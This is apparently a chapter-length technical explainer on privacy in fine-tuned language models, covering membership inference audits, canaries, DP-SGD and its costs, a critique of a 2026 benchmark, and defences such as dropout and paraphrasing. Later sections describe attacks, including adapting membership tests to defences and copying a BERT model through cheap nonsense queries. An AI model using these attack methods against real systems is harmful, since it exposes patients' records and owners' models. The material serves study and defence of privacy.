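The hospital can make a random split for its own audit, but an outsider can't. An outsider who sets a threshold using notes written after the model's release may end up detecting a new drug or a redesigned form. The hospital should also keep all of a patient's notes on the same side of the split. If staff paste text from one note into the next, splitting by note would put near-copies on both sides and make leakage look smaller than it is.

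Even with a clean split, the measurement covers only exact records. Duan and colleagues took a set of members, replaced one random token in each, and ran an attack at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members. The attack flagged fewer than 1% of the altered members. A note with one wrong token still contains nearly everything private in the original, so an attack's failure to flag altered records doesn't show that their contents are safe.

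### Weak attacks and averages

An attack can only establish a minimum for how much a model leaks. Even if it fails, a better attack may succeed. For example, one LoRA model looked safe when Marek and colleagues compared it with its base model, but it leaked heavily under RMIA.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences for image classifiers. One defence randomises the model's confidence scores without changing how it ranks the classes. Attacks that rely on confidence scores will fail against it, but an attack that uses only the predicted class may still work. When they adapted their attacks to each defence and targeted the most exposed records, they found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluations had.

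An average hides those records, as in the earlier example of the ten unusual patients. Reporting TPR at a low FPR doesn't solve this, because TPR is also an average over all members.

Aerni and colleagues therefore measured each record separately. They trained 20,000 classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, so that every image was in some training sets and absent from others. They then measured how often LiRA identified each image when it was present, using a threshold that wrongly flagged the image in only 0.1% of the runs without it. LiRA identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time, while the average over the dataset was 4%.

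Few testers can train 20,000 models. The researchers got nearly the same result with 64 by planting 500 canaries, which were images with random wrong labels, and measuring leakage only on those. Each canary was included in the training data of half the models and left out of the other half. This gives 16,000 tests on non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives, which is enough to measure. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead would have given a TPR of only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

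Canaries must suit the system being tested. Wrong labels can't be used to measure leakage from a training method that ignores labels. Canaries that resemble one another are also poor substitutes for rare records. A photograph of a boat on land is unusual, but a model trained on hundreds of them will learn that boats can be on land.

### Exposure

For text, a canary can contain a random secret, which lets the tester measure how much the model has learned about the secret. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this method and used it to test Smart Compose, Google's text-suggestion system.

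Suppose the hospital adds the sentence "The access code is 482913" to its training notes, having drawn the six digits at random. After training, a tester computes the model's loss on the same sentence with each of the million possible codes and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the real code has rank r among |Y| candidates, then

exposure = log₂|Y| − log₂ r

At rank 1, the exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.93. At rank 1,000 it is 9.97, and at rank 500,000 it is 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the codes in rank order.

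Exposure can rise long before the model would write the code unprompted. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to detect memorisation that doesn't appear in generated text. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. With 256 candidates it is 8, so an exposure of 8 could mean complete memorisation in that test but much less in a test with more candidates.

The baseline exposure is about 1.44, not zero, because that is the average when the model has learned nothing and the real code's rank is random. Reporting the highest exposure from several canaries raises the baseline further. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) did this with ten canaries, and the highest exposure among ten unlearned codes would average about 4.2.

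A good rank is statistical evidence because the code was drawn at random. A model that never trained on the code can rank it highly only by chance. The probability that the code lands in the top 1,000 is then one in 1,000, which follows from the draw and doesn't have to be estimated from other records.

### Auditing a privacy guarantee in one run

Auditors can also test a claim of differential privacy by randomly choosing which records to include in training. Older audits trained a model hundreds of times, with and without one record. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run.

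1. Prepare a set of canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once on the ordinary data and the included canaries.
3. Score every canary, for example by its loss.
4. Guess that the canaries with the strongest signs of membership were in the data and those with the weakest were not. Make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Before training, the odds that a canary is included are 1 to 1. If δ is zero, the guarantee allows the outcome of training to change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is correct with a probability of at most

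e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

If ε = 1, the auditor can expect to guess correctly at most 73% of the time. Suppose 90 of the auditor's 100 guesses are correct. That would be very unlikely at a success rate of 73%, and a standard calculation gives a lower limit for ε of about 1.6, with 95% confidence. The developer's claim that ε = 1 is then almost certainly false, perhaps because of a bug in the code.

The number of guesses limits how much leakage an audit can establish. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would establish only that ε is at least about 3.5, however badly the model leaked.

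When Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a claimed ε of 4, they found a lower bound on ε of 1.8. They had access to the weights at every training step, and the canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The gap may mean that the model leaked less than the guarantee allows, or that better canaries would have revealed more. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tries to design canaries that are easy to detect but don't disturb one another, which is difficult because they are all in one training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes another variant, in which the auditor makes groups of K canaries, trains on one from each group and then guesses which one was used.

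### Canaries for language models

Wrong labels have no obvious equivalent in free text. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) used tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data and left designing better canaries to later research.

Panda and colleagues built each canary from two tokens that occur once each in the fine-tuning data but never side by side, as Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. In their own version, Mitchell and colleagues repeat the pair 30 times to make a 60-token text. Ordinary records provide almost no evidence about what follows either token, so if the adapted model favours the pair, it probably learned the pair from the canary.

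Mitchell and colleagues compared these canaries with text from a chatbot set to a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. The resulting text is strange but keeps some of the structure of real emails. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails with LoRA, planting 3,000 canaries of each type in turn and holding back another 3,000. The high-temperature texts were the easiest to detect. Completely random tokens were harder to detect unless each canary appeared 30 times, which suggests that LoRA has trouble learning text that is too strange.

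The best canary also depends on the attack. Milder temperatures worked better when the attacker had to complete the last 10 tokens of a canary, because the model must be able to generate those tokens. In most of these tests, each canary appeared ten times and the canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, so the results are weak evidence about whether a detail that appears in only one note would leak. Under differentially private training, the high-temperature canaries sometimes leaked when no other type gave a significant result.

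### Two datasets and two hidden bits

The usual membership game has one training set, but an adapted model has two. Marek and colleagues proposed a version in which the challenger draws two random bits, a and b, for a record x.

1. If a = 1, the challenger adds x to the pretraining data. The challenger then trains the base model.
2. If b = 1, the challenger adds x to the adaptation data. The challenger then adapts the base model.
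3. The attacker receives x and one or both models, and guesses one or both bits.

They define four audits, which differ in what the attacker sees and knows.

| Audit | Models the attacker sees | What the attacker knows | What the attacker guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base | Neither bit | a |
| Adaptation | Adapted | Neither bit | b |
| Joint | Both | a = 0 | b |
| Joint | Both | a = 1 | b |
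| Joint | Both | a = b | Whether both are 0 or both are 1 |
| Pretraining after adaptation | Both | b = 0 | a |

In the joint audit, a patient's unpublished note has a = 0, meaning the base model did not train on it. Most attacks that subtract a public base model also address this case. If a journal has published the same text and the base model trained on it, then a = 1. The base model already predicts the text well, so the attacker has to detect what training on it a second time added. A tester who assumed a = 0 for every record could misjudge the risk to patients whose text was already in the base model's training data.

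The last audit tests whether adaptation changes the exposure of pretraining data. In the game as defined, the attacker has both models and can always ignore the adapted one, so the audit can't show that adaptation made the pretraining data safer. A company that keeps its base model secret would need a version in which the attacker sees only the adapted model, as in the attack by Abascal and colleagues.

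The audits also need very different amounts of compute. Drawing b again takes another fine-tuning run, but a new draw of a requires pretraining another base model. Hayes and colleagues could pretrain thousands of models only because none had more than a billion parameters.

### Membership inference as proof in a dispute

A clinic that suspects a company of fine-tuning a diagnostic model on its notes without permission might run a membership attack, get high scores and take them to court. *Auditing Training Data in Domain-adapted LLMs* (Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues, 2026) offers a membership test for LoRA models, meant for managing intellectual property and sensitive data. Its precision, the share of flagged records that were in the training data, was between 0.77 and 0.92. Even at 0.92, about one flagged record in twelve was not in the training data, and the error rate among flagged records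 would be higher if the training data included a smaller share of the tested records.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference tests cannot give convincing evidence about ordinary records. Suppose a court must decide whether a company trained its model on a clinic's notes. The court needs to know how often a model that had not trained on the notes would produce the same test scores. The clinic would have to train such models to find out, but it doesn't know the company's other data or exact methods.

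Known non-members are a poor substitute because notes written after the model's release differ from earlier ones, as the blind baselines showed. Notes from just before and just after the company's stated cutoff date are more alike, but that date may not separate members from non-members, since the company may have stopped collecting some data much earlier or updated the model since.

Another proposed test, comparing a published text with drafts that the author kept private, can mislead because publication changes the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on her novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it had trained on reviews and fan pages.

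Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members as members when they are close to a real member. They point out that an accused company could demonstrate this to a judge or jury.

Comparison with a public base model only partly helps the clinic, because similar notes from other clinics could also have raised the scores. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on large language models when it pools many documents. Testing many notes together doesn't solve the clinic's problem, though, because pooling strengthens any small difference in style between the suspected records and the comparison set as well as the weak membership signal.

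Zhang and colleagues propose using a random canary. Before sharing its records, the clinic adds a random nine-digit number to them, and later it ranks that number against others by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the number, the chance that the number ranks among the best k of |X| candidates is at most k/|X|. If the test requires the number to come first among 10,000 randomly drawn candidates, the false-positive rate is at most 1 in 10,000, whatever else the company did. The number must give no one a reason to repeat it elsewhere, and the clinic would presumably need to prove that it chose the number in advance.

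This gives a known false-positive rate for data that contains a canary. It can't help someone whose records are already circulating without one. A poor rank doesn't prove that the company didn't use the data, because the model may retain too little of a number it saw once, or the company may have removed the number. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) applies the idea to online services. An auditor opens an account, uploads realistic documents with hidden markers and tests whether the provider later trains on them.

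Zhang and colleagues also accept evidence from watermarks, which hide a random pattern in the choice of words, and from verbatim extraction. If a short prompt makes the model produce a long, unpredictable passage from the clinic's notes, a coincidence is very unlikely. The passage would have to contain more than stock medical phrases, and the clinic would have to disclose how many prompts it tried, because each one adds a chance of a lucky match.

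## Which defences protect the adaptation data, and at what cost?

For a model with fine-tuned weights, differentially private training is the only defence considered here that has a mathematical guarantee, but it makes the model worse, sometimes much worse. Methods such as dropout and early stopping reduce accuracy far less, but the evidence for them is only that certain attacks were less successful.

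### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. One unusual record can dominate that average. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits each record's contribution and then adds enough noise to hide it.

1. Draw a random batch, including each record with a small probability q.
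2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a set length C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random number to every coordinate, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.

Suppose a model has only two trainable weights, C and σ are both 1, and the batch contains three notes with gradients (3, 4), (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first gradient has a length of 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The other two are no longer than 1, so they stay the same. The three then add up to (0.3, 1.2). If the random noise is (0.5, −0.4), the noisy sum is (0.8, 0.8), and dividing by 3 gives about (0.27, 0.27). With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight falls by about 0.027.

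Without clipping and noise, the average would have been (0.9, 1.47), and nearly all of it would have come from the first note. After clipping, leaving that note out changes the sum by a vector of length 1. The noise in each coordinate is typically about that large, so someone who saw the update could not be sure whether the note was in the batch.

The noise in this example is also almost as large as the useful signal. With 1,000 notes in the batch, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the average gradient would stay roughly the same size. Private training therefore tends to work better with large batches.

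Every step leaks a little, and privacy accounting calculates the total ε from q, σ, the number of steps and the chosen δ. A small q lowers ε because a note can't affect a step whose batch doesn't include it. Extra steps raise ε less than proportionally. When each step leaks very little, taking four times as many steps roughly doubles ε. Developers usually choose ε and the length of training first, then calculate the σ they need.

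### Why a pretrained model makes this affordable

Early attempts to train language models with DP-SGD required a lot of computation and produced poor models. One suspected reason was the number of weights. A clipped gradient has a length of at most C regardless of model size, but step 4 adds noise for every weight. The length of the noise vector therefore grows with the square root of the number of weights, from about 1,000σC for a million weights to about 31,600σC for a billion.

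Memory was another obstacle, because step 2 needs a separate gradient for each record. For a model with a billion weights and a batch of 64 records, a simple implementation would have to store 64 billion numbers.

Pretraining on public data helps because it uses none of the privacy budget ε. It already covers grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of medicine, so the private stage only has to make a small change. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2022), Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can work well with a large pretrained model and suitable training settings, and that more weights did not generally make results worse. They also devised a way to clip gradients without storing each record's gradient for most layers, which brought memory use close to that of ordinary training.

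DP-LoRA applies the same five steps to LoRA's small matrices alone. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this reduces the number of trained values to about 1 million, so 64 separate gradients contain about 64 million numbers. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu et al., 2022) reports results for small trainable modules of this kind. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its best private RoBERTa-Large model was right 87.8% of the time at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy.

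In a 2026 benchmark by Marek and colleagues, private training on Pythia took 18 to 20 minutes with full fine-tuning, 5 to 16 minutes with LoRA (depending on the dataset), and less than 5 minutes with head-only training.

### What privacy costs now

Classification is an easier test than generating text, because noise often leaves the most likely label unchanged. The table gives Marek and colleagues' results for Pythia on SAMSum, where the model summarises chat conversations. The scores are ROUGE-1, measured against summaries written by people.

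| Method | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 44.3 | 38.8 | 21.5 |
| LoRA | 44.0 | 38.4 | 17.9 |
| Prefix tuning | 43.1 | 35.6 | 12.3 |
| Head only | 31.3 | 26.5 | 15.1 |

At ε = 8, full fine-tuning and LoRA lost about an eighth of their score. At ε = 0.1 they lost more than half.

The losses on unseen text are more discouraging. On SAMSum, the unadapted model had a loss of 2.747. LoRA reduced this to 2.313 without privacy and to 2.462 at ε = 8, so private training kept about two thirds of the improvement. At ε = 0.1 the loss was 2.761, slightly worse than with no adaptation. At this ε, all four methods had a higher loss than the unadapted model on all six of the benchmark's datasets. On German Wikipedia text, adaptation had almost no benefit even at ε = 8, with losses between 2.726 and 2.738 compared with 2.732 for the unadapted model.

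Marek and colleagues aimed for similar losses across the four methods, so a developer who sought the lowest loss, had more data or used a larger model might do better. But the hospital should at least check that its private model beats the free one it started from.

### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark was designed mainly to measure how much leakage remains after private training. Marek and colleagues tested nine base models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, seven of them pretrained on the Pile. Four of the six adaptation datasets came from the Pile, so they resembled the pretraining data of those seven models. These four were emails, computer code and two sets of book passages, only one of which had been in the pretraining data. The other two datasets, SAMSum and German Wikipedia, came from elsewhere.

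The strongest attack was RMIA with one shadow model. The table gives its average AUC against Pythia and lists data from the Pile as "similar".

| Method | Similar, ε = 8 | Different, ε = 8 | Similar, ε = 0.1 | Different, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Head only | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

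Without differential privacy, every average was at least 0.93, so private training made the attack harder. Marek and colleagues conclude that LoRA generally gives the best balance of privacy and quality. On computer code, for example, a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model had the same perplexity, but the AUC was 0.60 for the LoRA model and 0.83 for the fully fine-tuned one.

They also conclude that adaptation data leak more when they resemble the pretraining data, even if no records overlap. The claim about overlap looks sound, because at ε = 8 the average AUC was 0.76 for the book passages that Pythia had already trained on and 0.77 for those it had not.

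The evidence that similarity itself matters is weaker. At ε = 8, the overall averages were 0.78 for similar data and 0.73 for different data, and seven of the nine models had a higher average for similar data. But training only the head reversed the gap, and Pythia's whole gap comes from the German text. SAMSum's average was also 0.78.

A simpler attack, which compares each model with its public base, gives some independent support. At ε = 8, its average AUC was 0.55 on similar data and 0.51 on different data. One possible reason is that the base already predicts similar text well, so it can learn little from further training except the individual records. When Marek and colleagues tracked private training on such data epoch by epoch, the loss on unseen text fell by at most 0.015, while the attack kept improving.

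### The highest AUC that ε allows

The differential privacy guarantee at ε = 0.1 limits any attack's expected AUC tightly enough to serve as a check on the benchmark itself.

The AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random member x a higher score than a random non-member y. With a random split, a training run on otherwise the same data, but with y in place of x, was equally likely.

Suppose ε covers the replacement of one record by another. Then the chance of any outcome in one situation is at most e^ε times its chance in the other. "The attack ranks x above y" is such an outcome. It is the right answer in the first situation and the wrong answer in the second. The same holds, the other way round, for ranking y above x. Averaged over both situations, the chance of a right answer is therefore at most e^ε times the chance of a wrong one. Ignoring δ and tied scores,

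AUC ≤ e^ε · (1 − AUC), so AUC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 0.1 the ceiling is about 0.525. However, the usual accounting for DP-SGD covers adding or removing one record, so replacing x with y counts as two changes, which doubles the exponent and raises the ceiling to about 0.55. At ε = 8 the ceiling is above 0.999, so no realistic result could exceed it.

Other researchers have derived matching limits for an attacker who judges one record at a time. *That which we call private* (2019) shows that the attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR, can't exceed 1 − e^(−ε), or 9.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) also uses the guarantee in the opposite direction, which lowers the limit to 5 points at the same ε. The attacker's accuracy is then at most 52.5% in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. *Provable Membership Inference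 Privacy* (2022) proves that the accuracy limit is e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and can't be lowered in general, because an attacker can reach it against some private procedures.

### Results above the ceiling

Seven of the eight averages at ε = 0.1 in the benchmark table are above 0.55. Full fine-tuning on similar data reached 0.75. Some individual results were higher, such as 0.90 for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that Marek and colleagues fully fine-tuned on German Wikipedia. Luck is unlikely to explain so many large excesses over the ceiling, though it can push one training run above it.

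The detailed results point to the shadow model. When Marek and colleagues ran RMIA on the same Pythia models and changed only the reference, from the shadow model to the public base, the average AUC at ε = 0.1 was 0.51 for both kinds of data.

The shadow model was trained on another part of the target's dataset, and Marek and colleagues describe the attacker as having "an exact understanding of the data split". If that part included the records used as non-members in the test, the attack could succeed without any leakage from the target. Suppose the target was trained on the first of two notes but learned nothing from it, and has a loss of 2.5 on both. The shadow model was trained on the second note, so its losses are 2.5 and 2.0. RMIA looks for records on which the target does well compared with the shadow model. It would correctly pick the first note as the member, but only because the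 shadow model was trained on the second.

This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't mention the ceiling or explain the excess. It can't fully account for the excess if the shadow model was equally private. Swapping two records would then change the training data of two private models, which raises the ceiling to about 0.60, and four of the eight averages are above that too. To explain those four, the shadow model would need to have had weaker protection, or there may be an error in the code.

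The size of a "record" might also matter. Marek and colleagues joined all the texts in a dataset and cut them into chunks of 256 tokens, and their guarantee covers a single chunk. If every chunk of a document was on the same side of the split, the guarantee for the whole document would be weaker. About six related chunks would be enough to allow an AUC of 0.75, but only if the attack came close to the theoretical worst case. The choice of unit matters to the hospital either way, because a note of 1,000 tokens would span four or five chunks, and a guarantee of ε = 8 per chunk could amount to 32 or 40 for the note.

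The canary tests, which used no shadow model, also gave an odd result. Marek and colleagues put ten-token canaries in front of 1% of the records and measured exposure, which averages about 1.44 when a model has learned nothing. After full fine-tuning on similar data, canaries made of random tokens averaged 1.56 at ε = 8 but 3.74 at ε = 0.1, where privacy should have been much stronger. Every canary in a dataset drew on the same ten tokens, so the guarantee for a single record doesn't limit what the model can learn about those tokens across records. The shared tokens also mean that one chance shift in the model would move all the scores together. Some averages were well below 1.44, which also suggests chance played a large part.

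### Is ε = 8 too weak?

Marek and colleagues recommend keeping ε below 0.1, but their AUCs can't support that threshold. If an attack scores 0.75 when the model could account for at most 0.55, something else is raising the score and may also have inflated the results at ε = 8. The comparison with the public base doesn't have this problem, and its results were already close to guessing at ε = 8. However, it is a much weaker attack, so those results don't show that ε = 8 is safe.

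The better argument for a small ε is the guarantee that, at ε = 0.1, no attack can expect to find more than about 1.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. But with that protection, the hospital would have ended up with a model that, in these experiments, was worse than the one it downloaded.

Differential privacy with a large ε often protects data better in practice than its formal guarantee implies. The guarantee assumes an attacker who may know every record except one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows only that the training data are a random half of some larger collection. The paper constructs a procedure that has no finite ε, because changing one record can change its output with certainty. Even so, this attacker can be right about a record's membership at most two thirds of the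 time, because they are uncertain about the other records.

Audits of language models also find less leakage than the guarantee allows. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) used specially designed canaries to audit a model trained at ε = 4 and established that ε was at least about 1. The auditor could not train shadow models or tamper with gradients. On a small Qwen model trained without differential privacy, the new canaries raised the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate to 49.6%, from 4.2% with earlier canaries. Still, the true ε of the private model could be anywhere between 1 and 4.

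Two models with the same ε can also leak different amounts. A developer can reach ε = 8 with many small steps or a few large ones, and with large or small batches, and will normally pick the combination that gives the most accurate model. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) finds that this practice often increases measured leakage without changing the guarantee. The paper proposes choosing the settings for measured privacy as well as accuracy.

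A moderate ε seems reasonable when the base model is trustworthy and the attacker has ordinary knowledge. It's a poor choice when the base model may be malicious, since Feng and Tramèr's altered models leaked almost as much as the differential privacy guarantee permitted.

### Records that were already public

Differentially private adaptation does little to protect a record that was also in the pretraining data, because the guarantee doesn't limit what the base model already reveals. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2024) object more broadly in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* that text anyone can download may still be private in the ordinary sense. For example, someone may have posted a patient's details without permission, or the patient may have shared them with a support group without expecting a company to train on them. If a developer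 uses differential privacy to fine-tune a model pretrained on such text, calling the result "privacy-preserving" could mislead the people whose data were used in pretraining.

They also object that researchers usually test private fine-tuning on tasks that resemble the public pretraining data, so the results may be too optimistic about truly sensitive data, which are often unlike anything on the web. The losses on German text in the 2026 benchmark are consistent with this. They further point out that the largest models are too big for many organisations to run. A hospital that sends its notes to an outside company to use a better base model may lose more privacy than differential privacy provides, unless it uses secure joint computation.

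*Auditing Empirical Privacy Protection of Private LLM Adaptations* starts from the objection and uses RMIA to test the risks to both datasets.

One answer is that the guarantee is correct if stated correctly. Most of the hospital's notes have never been on the web, and for those patients the guarantee limits the added risk from the hospital's decision to use their records, which is the part of the risk the hospital controls. The book passages in the benchmark give this answer limited support, since earlier exposure in pretraining didn't make it easier to tell which of them were in the adaptation data. But that result doesn't show what the base model had already revealed, and Abascal and colleagues' attack inferred membership in the pretraining data from privately fine-tuned models.

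Another answer is to fix the first stage, either by pretraining only on text whose authors have agreed to it or by using DP for pretraining as well. Google used DP to pretrain VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025 with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It performed about as well as models trained without DP five years earlier. The objection is strongest where public pretraining helps most, because giving it up still greatly reduces performance.

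### Dropout and skipped layers

Many developers won't accept the drawbacks of differential privacy. Ran and colleagues tested four defences on Llama 2 models that they had fine-tuned with LoRA: dropout, weight decay (which penalises large values in LoRA's matrices), differential privacy, and leaving some layers out of the fine-tuning. Only dropout and leaving out layers reduced membership inference while keeping the models useful.

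Dropout randomly switches off a share of the trainable units at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a record through a precise combination of units. Developers commonly switch off a small share, but Ran and colleagues found that models still performed about as well with up to 95% switched off, while the AUC of the best attack fell by up to 0.154. With 99% switched off, the best attack on the chatbot data had an AUC of 0.543, compared with 0.721 in the main tests, but the model was noticeably worse. Dropout adds almost no computation to training. Even with dropout, attacks that used knowledge of the base model could still do better than those that didn't.

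The choice of layers to train had a larger effect. LoRA leaks less when it covers only the attention inputs, and Ran and colleagues found a similar benefit from training only the part of each feed-forward layer that returns the signal to its normal width. The table shows the best attack's AUC and the perplexity on unseen text for news classification.

| Model | All layers: AUC | All layers: perplexity | Compressing part only: AUC | Compressing part only: perplexity |
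|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.603 | 1.631 | 0.559 | 1.680 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.721 | 1.525 | 0.584 | 1.543 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.765 | 1.098 | 0.585 | 1.110 |

For Llama 2, this method removed about two thirds of the attack's advantage over guessing and raised perplexity only slightly. If the result holds for other tasks, the method improves privacy with very little loss in performance. But news classification is an easy task, and a model that has to learn to write clinical notes may need the layers that this method leaves unchanged.

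None of the *LoRA-Leak* attacks used in these tests was designed for a model trained with heavy dropout or with most layers frozen. An attacker who knew about the defence could train a shadow model in the same way and use it to learn how to tell members of the training data from non-members. Marek and colleagues' non-private LoRA model on SAMSum looked safe until they tried a matched shadow model, so the hospital should run a similar test before relying on the 0.585.

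### Stopping early

Stopping training early reduces leakage and saves money, but much leakage remains at the usual stopping point, where the loss on unseen text stops improving. For more privacy, the hospital would have to stop sooner and accept a less accurate model, and even after one epoch EZ-MIA could identify many members of the training set.

Early stopping can look more protective than it is, depending on which attack is used to test it. When Ran and colleagues fine-tuned models on chatbot conversations, attacks that used the base model worked better than those that didn't in the early epochs, but worse once the models had badly overfitted. A developer who tested only attacks that don't use the base model would therefore underestimate the leakage at an early stopping point.

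### Rewriting the training texts

SOFT (selective data obfuscation in LLM fine-tuning), which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the data instead of the training. Before fine-tuning, the developer identifies the records likely to give membership attacks the strongest signal, replaces them with paraphrases written by a language model, and leaves the rest unchanged. The developer can choose how many records to rewrite, trading some accuracy for less leakage. In tests on text from six fields, SOFT made attacks less successful and kept the models competitive with ordinary fine-tuning.

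Selective rewriting makes sense because leakage is uneven. If a small share of the records accounts for most of the leakage, the rest can keep their exact wording.

Paraphrasing clinical notes before training can defeat a membership test without protecting the patients. Suppose the model trains on this paraphrase of a hospital's note: "A 61-year-old woman, Ms Okafor, was admitted on 3 March with chest pain radiating to her left arm." An attack that tests the original note's exact wording should fail, because that wording is no longer in the training data. But the model may still have learned her name, her age and the date.

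An attacker who adapted to this defence would paraphrase the note in several ways, perhaps with the same language model the hospital used, then score each version and keep the best result. A data extraction attack wouldn't need the original wording. The hospital could ask for paraphrases that leave out names and dates, which would remove the most obvious identifiers. A rare combination of illnesses would be harder to disguise, because the model needs to learn about the illnesses to be useful.

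## How can an adapted model be copied by querying it?

An outsider with no interest in the hospital's patients may still want its model. The basic attack for copying it has three steps.

1. Choose inputs, such as public medical texts.
2. Send them to the model being copied (the victim) and record its answers.
3. Fine-tune a base model on the pairs, treating the victim's answers as correct.

The attacker doesn't need labeled inputs, because the victim model supplies the labels. Prices and rate limits cap the number of queries, so attackers try to learn as much as possible from each one. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes attempts to copy a language model's abilities in general from attempts to copy a single ability. Copying an adapted model is usually closer to the second.

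### Accuracy and agreement

A copy can be good in two different ways. Its accuracy is the share of test inputs it gets right. Its agreement with the victim is the share on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong:

agreement = (number of test inputs x with copy(x) = victim(x)) / (number of test inputs)

Suppose the hospital's model and a copy of it each sort 100 test notes into pneumonia or heart failure, and each gets 90 right. If both get the same 10 notes wrong, they agree on all 100. If they have no errors in common, they agree on only 80. Someone who wants a rival product cares about accuracy, but agreement matters more to someone who wants to use the copy to find inputs that the hospital's model will get wrong.

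High agreement doesn't prove copying, though. If two hospitals separately trained models that were each 90% accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the models would agree on about 82% of notes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In practice they would probably agree on more, since some notes are hard for any model.

### Copying BERT with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that an attacker can copy a model while knowing little about its training data. They made the victim models by fine-tuning the large version of BERT on four tasks. The attacker started from the same public model and had none of the training data.

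The attacker queried the victim model with either strings of words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary or real Wikipedia text unrelated to the task. For tasks that need a pair of texts, a simple rule produced the second text. To ask a question about a passage, for example, the attacker picked words from the passage at random, put a word like "what" in front and added a question mark. One resulting question was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The victim model answered with a string of words from the equally meaningless passage.

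The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD) and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. Each attack used as many queries as the victim had training examples.

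| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed to train | 66.8 |

The BoolQ copy's accuracy overstates how well it works, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Its accuracy rose to 72.7% with 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516.

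More queries also helped on SQuAD. With Wikipedia text, the copy scored 72.4 with a tenth as many queries as the victim had training examples, 86.1 with the same number and 89.4 with ten times as many. With random words, it scored 79.1 with the same number and 85.8 with ten times as many. On SST-2, the copy already scored 89.6% with a tenth as many queries as training examples, costing about $6.

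Each real training example is still much more useful than a query. A model trained on a tenth of the true SQuAD data scored 84.1, and the attacker needed about five times as many Wikipedia queries to reach 83.8. The attack works because queries are cheap, while the victim's owner had to pay people to write and label the original examples.

Hiding the victim model's probabilities and returning only its predicted label barely reduced the copy's accuracy, which fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST-2, from 77.8% to 77.1% on MNLI and from 66.8% to 66.0% on BoolQ.

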